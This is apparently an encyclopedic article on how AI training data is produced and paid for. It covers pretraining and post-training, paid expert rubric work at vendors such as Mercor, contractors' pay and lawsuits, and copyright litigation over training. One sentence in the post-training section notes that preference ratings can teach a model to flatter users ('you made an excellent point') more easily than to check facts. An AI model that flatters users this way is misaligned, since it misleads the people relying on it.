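# Incentives for people to keep producing new training data as AI automates their work

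## What frontier data is and why its supply could shrink

Training data is the text, code, images, recordings and human judgements from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn mostly from material that people produced for other reasons, including encyclopedia articles, novels, computer programs and answers on advice forums. These models now write articles, programs and answers themselves, doing a growing share of the work that used to produce such material. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask who will keep producing new material and who, if anyone, should pay for it.

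### What data does in training

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a copyright suit that thirteen authors brought against Meta over its Llama models, describes the process. The software takes a passage, removes a word, predicts the missing word, adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. About two thirds of the data for the first two versions of Llama came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub, collections of books, and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. When someone explains to a stranger on Stack Exchange why a program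 crashes, the explanation can therefore help a model learn programming. The training data also limits what a model can produce. The court gives the example of an image model whose training data contained only one bridge, the Golden Gate. If a user asks that model for a bridge, it will probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge.

Post-training comes later and uses a smaller, selected set of data to shape how the model performs tasks and answers people. In a common version, a person reads two answers to the same question, such as whether antibiotics help against a cold, and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the model towards the answers that people prefer. *Feeding the machine*, a news feature on the companies that supply these ratings, points out that they are a crude signal. A model can learn to tell users they have made an excellent point more easily than it can learn to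 check facts against reliable sources.

Reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, works by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. People supply the task and the means of scoring it, and the model writes the answers. The score may come from a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by a human expert. A tax lawyer might write a question about the sale of a family business along with twenty criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right filing deadline and accounts for the seller's move abroad mid-year. A second model then checks every attempt against the list. The score may also come from a verifier, which is anything that can tell good output from bad without a person judging each case. For a programming task, the verifier can be a set of software tests. Once somebody has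 written the tests, they can score a million attempts with no further human work.

At any of these stages, frontier data is data that teaches a model something it does not yet know or cannot yet do. The phrase comes from the AI industry. Wang (2024), in *Scale's Series F*, used it when announcing a billion-dollar financing for Scale AI, a company that sells training data, to describe data that pushes models towards complex reasoning and independent work as agents. Economists have a similar concept. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) defines the quality of a data point as the amount of new information it adds for prediction. By either definition, data stops being frontier data once models have learned what it teaches. A forum answer explaining a common programming error may have taught a 2020 model something but would teach a current one almost nothing. An answer about a bug in software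 released last week will be frontier data for a while.

### By-product data and purpose-made data

Most pretraining material is a by-product of things people did for other reasons. Programmers wanted working code, forum members wanted to help or show off, and doctors wrote case notes to tell the next doctor what had happened. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2018) uses a growth model that assumes each unit of consumption produces one unit of data. For example, each mile driven in a car with sensors adds to the record of how people drive.

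Purpose-made data, like the lawyer's rubric above, is produced to train models. The two kinds of data have different markets. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) distinguishes licences, which pay for access to existing material, from commissions, which pay for new material. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, is a licence for journalism written for readers. Mercor, which connects AI developers with specialists paid by the hour, sells commissions and had reached annual revenue of about $450 million. AfterQuery, another seller of expert data, argues that the web mostly contains finished outputs, while the data whose scarcity now limits models rarely appears online and takes an expert about eight hours to produce. AfterQuery has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right about finished outputs, since a published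 program seldom shows the approaches its author tried and abandoned. The use of purpose-made data has also spread beyond post-training. *How frontier labs build pre-training datasets*, by Toloka, also a vendor, counts specialised human data as the fastest-growing ingredient of pretraining.

Automation threatens by-product data most directly, because this data stops being recorded when people stop doing the work that produces it. For example, a doctor might see a patient with an unusual rash, try a drug, find that it makes things worse and write this down. If an AI system chooses the treatment and the doctor only approves it, the doctor's observation and reasoning are not recorded, even though nobody decided to stop producing medical data.

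The AI system would also leave a record of its work, but that record may not be as good. *Generative AI and Data Quality* gives one reason. People cannot consult the whole historical record, so they rely more on their own observation and experiment, and their actions produce new information. An AI system draws on all past data, which makes it more productive today but also more likely to repeat existing patterns. The paper's calibration puts the information in AI-generated data at 8% of that in human data, for the tasks that generative AI performs. That number deserves little weight because it rests on experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers trained models repeatedly on model output. The paper's reasoning is more useful, and it allows for cases where AI-generated data is better than human data. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, surpassed its human-trained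 predecessor by playing against itself.

How far could the supply fall if people simply asked a model instead of finding things out? Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, offers a small model with a definite answer. Count a correct answer as worth 1. A person who investigates pays a cost *c* and is always right, so nets 1 − *c*. A person who asks the model pays almost nothing and is right with probability *a*, the model's accuracy. People drift towards whichever pays better, and the drift stops only when *a* = 1 − *c*. Facts also change, at a rate *u* between one model and the next, so the model can hold that accuracy only if a share *f* of its training text comes from people who investigated for themselves. If copying adds no errors of its own, that share is

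*f* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

With *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.05, the model settles at 70% accuracy and about 12% of the text is fresh. When the cost *c* doubles to 0.6, accuracy settles at 40% and about 3.5% of the text is fresh. The supply shrinks most where knowledge is hardest to get, but it does not vanish, because people go back to investigating when the model is bad enough. Le has checked this equilibrium only by simulation, without real users.

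Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic result. In their model, a person's effort produces knowledge of their own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Nobody considers the shared part when deciding how hard to try. AI advice tailored to the individual removes much of the private reason for effort, so general knowledge declines. That makes each person's effort less valuable, so the decline doesn't correct itself. If effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the tailored advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero while the personal advice stays good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI only recycles general knowledge, whereas AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures added to it. This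 is a fair objection, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves find that some general knowledge survives once AI can generate its own data. The main difference from Le's model is whether people notice the loss. In Le's model they get wrong answers and react, whereas here the answers they care about stay good while the general knowledge that nobody is responsible for declines.

### Nonrivalry, total value and marginal value

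Data is nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without depleting it. Jones and Tonetti contrast it with a kilogram of rice. If one person eats the rice, nobody else can, but any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images. This makes it wasteful to lock existing data away. It also weakens the bargaining position of whoever made the data, since a developer can use one copy of a forum answer to train all its models.

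Data is nonrival, but it can still become less useful with age. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that text for training language models has an effective half-life of roughly seven years. If that is even approximately right, developers cannot rely on existing data indefinitely.

The value of a piece of data to a buyer depends on what data the buyer already has. Its marginal value, which is what it adds to the rest, can be tiny even when the total value of the collection is high. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Yet Meta's own expert witness in the litigation estimated that a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was "no different from noise". Thousands of books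 teach grammar, narrative and the dates of the Second World War, so removing one would have no detectable effect, but removing all of them would make the model worse.

Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the bargaining position of people whose data trains AI, replied in April 2025 that the 0.06% figure matters only if every author bargains alone. If everyone who ever contributed data acted together, they could claim credit for all of the model's performance. Neither extreme is realistic, and Vincent would rather see estimates for economic sectors, firms and interest groups. The size of the group depends on how well creators can organise, so it can't be chosen on purely technical grounds.

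If data is priced by what each additional piece adds, the price can be close to zero even for material that is indispensable as a whole. But marginal value does not always fall as data accumulates. In search data, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, each new observation can be worth more to a firm that already holds many. Frontier data has a high marginal value almost by definition, but only until the model has learned it. For example, a developer may pay well for the first clear explanation of a new tax rule but have little use for later ones.

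### The incentive problem

A person puts time and effort into making something new, such as a biographer who spends years in archives or an engineer who spends a weekend tracing a fault and writes up the cause. A model learns from the result, usually without any payment to the person who made it. Of the 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven compensated the original creators. The model then competes with that person for the same readers or clients, at a tiny fraction of the time and cost, so anyone who foresees the competition has less reason to do the work.

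The *Kadrey* court used biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson as an example. It reasoned that Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its buyers, but lesser-known biographies would lose theirs to AI-generated ones, and fewer people would write such books. Meta still won because the thirteen authors suing it produced no evidence of this kind of harm to their own sales. Two days earlier, Judge Alsup of the same district court had dismissed the worry in a case against the AI developer Anthropic, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing works. The *Kadrey* court replied that teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable one person to produce countless books with almost no effort. This reply seems right as economics, whether or not it holds up as copyright law.

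Models can also compete with people without matching the quality of their work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that when buyers cannot easily tell deep human work from generated work, they stop trying and judge everything alike, which puts people who spent years learning at a disadvantage.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) finds that people lose the incentive to create when developers can use their material for free. It also finds that giving creators strong individual rights to sell their material leaves the incentive too weak, because a dominant buyer (a monopsony) can hold prices down.

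### Six positions and four questions

Some people want developers to pay experts by the hour to write the tasks, answers and rubrics that models need. Others favour licences, under which developers pay publishers, platforms or authors for permission to train on their material. Contributor shares would tie a person's payment to what the model earns. A data dividend would use money from AI firms to pay the whole public, because the public helped create the data. Supporters of volunteer projects such as Wikipedia want to sustain unpaid contributors, whom payment per item might not motivate at all. Others expect the problem to disappear because models will soon make their own training data and check it with verifiers.

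These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether people have produced less since generative AI arrived, since without a shortfall there is little to fix. The second is whether fresh human data keeps its value as models improve, or whether developers can find a technical fix for model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own output. The third is whether payment brings in the data that models lack or just more of what they already have. The fourth is how much bargaining power data gives people over AI developers, given that each person's contribution has so little marginal value.

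## Paying experts by the hour to teach models

The most direct way to keep people producing training data is to pay them for it. If programmers stop explaining bugs to strangers for free, an AI company can hire programmers to explain them. Mercor, micro1, Surge, Scale and Handshake have built a large industry doing this. They recruit lawyers, doctors, physicists and screenwriters as contractors, mostly at an hourly rate, and sell what the contractors write to AI companies.

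### The case for wages

Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models increase the need for human experts, writing that "as models grow more capable, the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". A more capable model is useful in more jobs, and each job requires knowledge that no model starts with, both of how people do the task and of how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and Foody holds that all of them contain routines on which nobody has yet tested a model. So every gain in general ability makes more work worth teaching to models, and the pay attracts experts to teach it. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network.

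In *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, micro1 founder Ansari (2026) expects models to learn from people forever, because when a machine takes over a task, people move on to new work that then becomes routine and ready to automate. Ansari adds that even a model that makes its own training data needs people to set the objective and decide what a good result looks like. Ansari also reports that more than 1,000 lawyers work through micro1 and earn about 20% more on average than they would in a law firm.

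The trillion dollars in the title comes from a short calculation. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on labour. Ansari assumes that people spend a quarter of their working time on actual work rather than meetings and coordination, and that they do a fifth of that work in a form that can train models. That gives 5% of labour spending, or $2.5 trillion, which Ansari reduces to about $1 trillion. Neither fraction is based on data. For comparison, industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* estimate that AI developers spent a little over $10 billion on training data in 2025.

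Both chief executives sell the service they praise, and Foody's essay announces a funding round, so their customers' behaviour is better evidence. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist quoted in *Feeding the machine*, points out that if the developers' hopes were right, they would need less human data as their models improved. In 2025 they spent more on it than ever, and on data for increasingly narrow uses. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls the trainers a clear example of new work that AI has created. This supports Foody for now. But spending would also rise during a one-off effort to write down what experts already know, so the increase doesn't show whether the demand will last.

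### One job from interview to training run

Dzieza (2026), a feature for The Verge (also titled *你可能會是下個目標*), draws on interviews with more than thirty people who do this work. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. She answered an advertisement for copywriting that paid at least $45 an hour. It led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She signed the contract, agreed to a background check and installed software to monitor her computer.

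Katya joined several hundred people who were writing requests that a user might make to a chatbot. Nobody told her whose model she was training. For each request, they wrote the ideal answer, called a golden output, and a detailed rubric. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Some other projects accept only "stumpers", requests on which the current model fails, because a developer has no use for tasks that its model can already do. This is a practical test for frontier data, since workers have to find something the model gets wrong before they can submit anything. Some workers also write a reasoning trace, which sets out every step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or bankers acts as the staff of a company for several days and produces a hundred or more emails, slides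 and forecasts. A second team then sets tasks inside this imaginary company until the model fails. The resulting data includes the intermediate steps that AfterQuery says the web lacks.

People often spend ten hours or more refining a single rubric, according to *Feeding the machine*. A medical benchmark that OpenAI published has nearly 50,000 criteria. On its question about an unresponsive neighbour, a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 further criteria. Developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Average pay at Mercor is above $85 an hour, according to *Mercor*, Sacra's profile of the company for investors. At that rate and ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would cost about $85 million in pay alone.

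The developer then uses the tasks and rubrics for reinforcement learning. If a task involves software, the model practises in a reinforcement learning environment, a simplified copy of the program. Deeptune, a startup that Mercor bought in 2026, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. After training, the developer looks at how the batch changed the model and decides what to order next.

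### Pay, cancellations and lawsuits

In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are offers rather than actual earnings, and most are upper limits. Pay varies widely, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week.

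Contractors' earnings depend as much on their hours as on their rate. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, describe the payment system they work on at Mercor, which in May paid out over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That is roughly $470 a week per person, or five to six hours' work at the average rate. Some contractors earn far more, including a playwright who told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month, so many others must earn very little.

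Work can also stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, describes signing up for 20 hours a week over two months. The project offered about 10 hours a week and ended after two weeks, with no warning even to the manager. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job at $16. Nearly all of the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, demands rose while pay and the time allowed fell. A Mercor spokesperson replied that contract work can pause or end whenever a client's needs change, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

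The work stops and starts partly because of how developers train models. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. It pauses to see how the first batch affected the model, then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the price the vendor quoted is too low, so the vendor cuts contractors' pay or hurries them. Keeping contractors waiting costs the vendor nothing, so it recruits more than it needs.

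This treatment can spoil the data. Vendors sell knowledge that came from a person, and they forbid contractors to use AI. But when one retail specialist's target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she asked chatbots for requests that a chatbot would fail at, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. Paying by the hour doesn't guarantee that the work draws on a person's expertise, so buyers have to check for that separately.

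As independent contractors, these workers have no right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. By March 2026 they had brought three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that it controls their work so closely that the law should treat them as employees. Surge and Scale faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, a law firm suing Mercor, compares the vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago. Drivers had an advantage over data workers because they must work in a particular city and can press for rules there, whereas a data company can recruit somewhere cheaper. The $16 rate on the Meta project was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states where the rate was below the minimum, but that people already on the project could continue. If the workers win, vendors will have to pay for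 some of the time workers spend waiting, which would probably mean steadier work for fewer people.

A security breach in spring 2026 led to a second set of disputes. Hackers reached Mercor through an attack tied to LiteLLM, a software tool it used, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported the first lawsuits that followed, and Sacra counts five contractors who sued. Contractors have to hand over a good deal of personal information to get the work, and the advertised rates don't reflect the risk of a breach.

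### The size and structure of the market

Reports on this industry often mix up three amounts. Gross revenue is everything that customers pay a vendor in a given period. A run rate is revenue from a recent period, such as the latest month, scaled up to a year. Payouts are the part of gross revenue that goes to the contractors.

The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* covers Handshake, a job site for graduates that began supplying contractors to train AI in 2025. The five vendors' figures are not directly comparable because they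 measure different things in different years.

| Vendor | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | About $3 billion | Estimated run rate, end of October 2026 | Sacra |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Run rate for AI training, 2026 | The Information |
| Surge | Over $1 billion | Reported revenue, 2024 | *Feeding the machine* |
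| Scale | $870 million | Reported revenue, 2024 | *Feeding the machine* |
| micro1 | $100 million | Run rate, July 2025 | *Feeding the machine* |

Mercor's two amounts are compatible because annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve, which for a company growing this fast is far more than it has taken in during any year so far. In September 2025, for example, Foody announced annualised revenue of $500 million, while the growth reported by The Information implies that Mercor took in about $360 million in all of 2025.

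Contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to Sacra. For the first half of 2026 that would be between $370 million and $430 million, which fits the $2 million a day that Mercor's engineers report. Mercor's costs and profit come out of the rest. In November 2026 investors put $750 million into the funding round that Foody announced, valuing Mercor at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The valuation reflects what investors expect from Mercor's share, so it is weak evidence of what experts will earn.

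Companies that relied on older kinds of data work, such as paying crowds of people pennies to label pictures of cats and dogs, have done worse. Appen, an Australian company that grew large on labelling, lost 97% of its stock market value between August 2020 and late 2025. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes how expert gigs gained ground through 2026. Experts now make up 30% of participants on the British platform Prolific. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the end of Sama, another annotation company. Sama blamed lawsuits in its letter to creditors, so its closure is weak evidence that demand for labelling has collapsed. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, says that developers still buy the old kinds of data as well as the new. Thousands of people tag videos for Meta, which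 suggests the same.

### What is left to teach

Some research supports Foody's claim about untested occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, with a government list of 18,797 tasks that make up 923 occupations. A language model matched test questions to tasks, and a task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, in 208 occupations, were covered. The paper estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

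That 90% is a poor guide to future orders. The researchers left out benchmarks that models had already mastered, so a task can appear uncovered because models do it well. They also limited the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs, and they call the results provisional because any incomplete list understates coverage. A model may also handle an untested task by generalising from related ones. The list includes roofers as well as accountants, so much of the uncovered time is spent on work that a chatbot can't do at a keyboard. The map is useful for finding where measurement is missing, but Mercor also sells measurement.

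It finds that tests are more likely to cover an occupation when the total wages paid in it are larger. Lawyers' tasks are heavily covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks are hardly covered at all, even though AI is about as relevant to their work. If spending on training data follows the same pattern, it will go to the big, well-paid professions and bypass many smaller ones, so the market could grow for years and still miss a lot of what people know.

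### Few buyers and a single sale

Most of the money comes from about half a dozen AI developers. Foody has compared Mercor's dependence on a few customers to that of the chip designer Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers. Appen got 80% of its revenue from five companies before its fall. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, rival developers moved their orders elsewhere, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and Dina (2026) counts Meta as a lost customer in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

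Mercor is trying to widen its market. It now sells to ordinary companies that want to adapt open models to their own work, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans to open an Asian office and seek business from Chinese developers too. If it succeeds, the objection will be weaker, but for now the market is close to the one Dai and colleagues worry about, in which a dominant buyer can hold prices down. Secrecy also helps the buyers. Contractors aren't allowed to say which model they trained or describe the work in any detail, so they can't use the experience to ask for better pay. Matthew McMullen, a longtime industry executive, told Dzieza that this silence gives developers their pricing power. Daron Acemoglu, whose model of knowledge collapse is even more pessimistic, fears a race to the bottom unless contributors form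 something like a union.

A contractor also sells each rubric only once. Rubrics are nonrival, so the developer can reuse them in every later training run without paying again. One-time payment need not discourage contractors, since plenty of people build houses they won't own, but selling a rubric also lowers the value of the seller's remaining knowledge. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year found in late 2025 that he was lucky to manage one, because the model could now find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work. New vacancies were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

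Foody would presumably reply that demand moved to other fields, as it did. But a wage of $85 an hour doesn't cover the ten years the linguist spent becoming an expert. Universities and employers have so far paid for that training because they wanted linguists for other reasons. If automation removes those careers, the vendors will have fewer experts to recruit. Hourly pay is therefore a good way to collect existing expertise but a weaker way to produce new expertise, unless the work becomes steady enough for people to train for it. In any case, developers will keep paying only while human data is worth its price compared with synthetic data, a comparison that researchers have begun to test.

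### Training a replacement

One documentary maker compared training AI to digging one's own grave. According to Axios' *New gig alert*, other workers are betting that it is the only way to stay relevant. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) analyses this choice with a principal-agent model, in which a manager hires a worker but can't observe their effort. The worker may train an "AI twin" that imitates how they work.

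Working hard costs the worker an amount *c*. A good result then follows with probability *p*₁. If the worker leaves the job to the twin, the probability is *p*₀, which is lower. The manager sees only the result, and so offers a bonus *t* for a good one and nothing for a bad one. Effort is worthwhile only if the extra chance of the bonus covers its cost, which means that the manager must offer at least *t* = *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker can expect to gain

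*p*₁*t* − *c* = *c* / (*p*₁/*p*₀ − 1).

Training is free in this model. It raises both probabilities and lowers *c*, so the worker and manager together do best if the worker trains the twin as much as possible. But the worker cares about the gain above, which shrinks when *c* falls, because an easier job needs a smaller bonus. The gain grows when the twin improves proportionally faster on its own than the worker and twin do together, because the manager then finds it harder to tell from the result whether the worker made an effort and has to offer a larger bonus.

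Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 10, *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.4. The bonus is then 25 and the worker's gain is 10. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6 and lowers *c* only to 9, the bonus rises to 30 and the gain to 18, so the worker benefits from training the twin. If the same training instead lowers *c* to 4, the gain falls to 8, less than the original 10. The worker then does better by refusing, even though training would make the work easier and the results better.

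Workers who train the twin also risk dismissal. Suppose a good result is worth 80 to the manager and a bad one nothing. Before training, the manager keeps 44 after pay by using the worker and twin together, and 32 by using the twin alone. After the first kind of training, the figures are 45 and 48, so the manager lets the worker go. If a good result were worth 200, the worker would stay. A worker who can foresee this stops training the twin just short of the point where the manager would earn more from the twin alone, which Wu and Sundararajan call the displacement threshold. Short-sighted workers train the twin fully and, if that takes them past the threshold, lose the job in the next period. The risk is greatest in low-stakes work and where the twin saves the most effort immediately.

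The model fits Mercor's contractors only in part. They get paid for the training itself, which removes one reason to hold back, and few of them work for the company that buys the data. It also wouldn't help one lawyer to keep quiet while thousands of others sell the same knowledge. The model fits people who still have a position to protect, and their employers, much better. Sacra expects that banks, consultancies and law firms won't share their internal workflows with developers who could automate their business, and describes Mercor as a way to reach those firms' former employees instead. Many of the people who spoke to Dzieza had already lost their usual work. So wages probably attract people with little left to protect most easily, while those with the most current knowledge have good reason not to share it.

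Wu and Sundararajan also consider a twin that gets worse without fresh input because products, markets or rules change. The manager then has more reason to keep the worker, even one who trained the twin too generously. Foody's claim about lasting demand is most convincing here. A tax lawyer will have something new to teach after every budget, unlike the linguist, whose theories don't change. For the remaining cases, Wu and Sundararajan suggest giving workers part ownership of the system they train, but warn that the cost of the contracts and the difficulty of working out who contributed what could outweigh the benefit.

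## Licensing content to AI developers

Licences pay for work that people made for readers, listeners or each other, whereas hourly contracts pay people to write for AI training. Licensing could therefore, in principle, support production of the by-product data that automation threatens most directly. The price of a licence depends on what the developer may lawfully do without one, which American courts have not settled.

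### The dispute over a right to refuse

Supporters of enforceable rights argue that if authors can refuse to license their work, developers have to make offers and bargain over a price, as in other markets. The most useful work earns the most, so novelists and trade journals learn what is worth producing. Dai and colleagues trace this view to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that owners and users will bargain to an efficient arrangement once property rights are clear. The publishers' trade body Digital Content Next makes the same case for copyright, saying that the law protects the incentive to create original work and asking what would be left without it.

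Fagan (2026) gives a reason specific to AI. Search engines used to send readers to websites, which earned money from the visits. AI summaries now answer many questions on the results page, so fewer people click through. Site owners respond with paywalls, blocks on crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) and lawsuits. Developers therefore risk losing good material just as they come to depend on it more. A licence fee could replace some of the site owners' lost income.

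The other side holds that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The US government joined this side on 1 September 2026. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that copyright exists to add to public knowledge and pays authors only as a means to that end. It also argues that if developers had to pay for everything, perhaps only the largest companies could afford to train a model, and most of the fees would go to old media companies because they own the most text. Developers in countries that ignore American copyright would then have an advantage.

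The worry about cost is reasonable, but it applies to existing voluntary deals too. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes these deals as a form of private governance that strengthens the biggest firms. Reddit, for example, sold Google and OpenAI a regular supply of new posts, and the deals also committed Reddit to Google's cloud service and made OpenAI an advertising partner. A startup may be able to train on the open web for free, but it has no cloud service or advertising budget to offer Reddit.

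Opponents of mandatory licensing also doubt that it could work at the scale of the web. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that developers can make deals only with large, concentrated owners, and that those owners can't supply all the text a leading model needs. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, replies that developers put speed to market ahead of the law and now claim licensing is impossible so that they don't have to pay for it. Both can be right, because Stratton is writing about publishers and Sag about everyone else. If so, licences are unlikely to solve the incentive problem, because someone who explains a software bug on a forum has no publisher, and nobody will negotiate with them over one answer.

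A more basic objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a licence doesn't stop a company from replacing the people who made the material. For example, a record label can train a model on music it already owns the rights to and hire fewer musicians. A stronger right to refuse AI training would belong to the label rather than the musicians.

### What American courts have decided

A judge deciding whether copying is fair use weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first and last matter most. Copying for a new purpose is "transformative", which favours the copier, while copying that takes buyers away from the original counts against fair use. The Department of Justice says that building a model is a different purpose from entertaining or educating readers. Publishers answer that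 people then use the model for entertainment and education.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a library from millions of books on pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Judge Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports.

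Anthropic paid the settlement because of where it got the books, so the amount is not a price for training data. The payment covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of a book and scans it owes the author nothing more. That leaves the author with very little bargaining power, since the developer can always buy a copy at the shop price instead of a licence.

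Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, but the decision is less favourable to developers than that result suggests. Judge Chhabria found Meta's use of the thirteen authors' books highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They lacked evidence of such harm, but Chhabria made clear that it could have changed the outcome, and he thought developers would often need permission. In June 2026 the authors asked him to authorise an appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports. They pointed out that judges had given conflicting answers to the same question.

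On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use when it upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup. Ross had built a rival search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a case. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* found that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges for protecting the headnotes at all, because there are only so many ways to state a point of law. The important difference for licensing is that Ross competed directly with the company whose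 material it used, which most authors can't show as easily about AI developers.

The largest case, which The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, was still undecided in November 2026. Other publishers and authors have joined it in the same New York court, and all sides have asked the judge to rule without a full trial. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each. The usual legal minimum is $750 per work, so damages would start at about $8.1 billion if the court counted every work separately. Evidence of harm is also in dispute in this case. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers withdrew a key study after it emerged that their lawyers had helped fund it without disclosing this.

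Whether a market for licences can form depends partly on whether courts count lost licence fees as harm, which is disputed in the New York case. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, since an author loses a fee only if the law entitles the author to charge one, which is the question in dispute. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies in its brief that licensing markets for AI training already exist, so losing sales in them is real harm. It cites a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco over photocopied journal articles, in which the appeals court for New York counted lost licence fees because publishers had a working system for selling such licences. If the judge in the New York case follows that ruling, every licence that OpenAI signs makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it may train for free.

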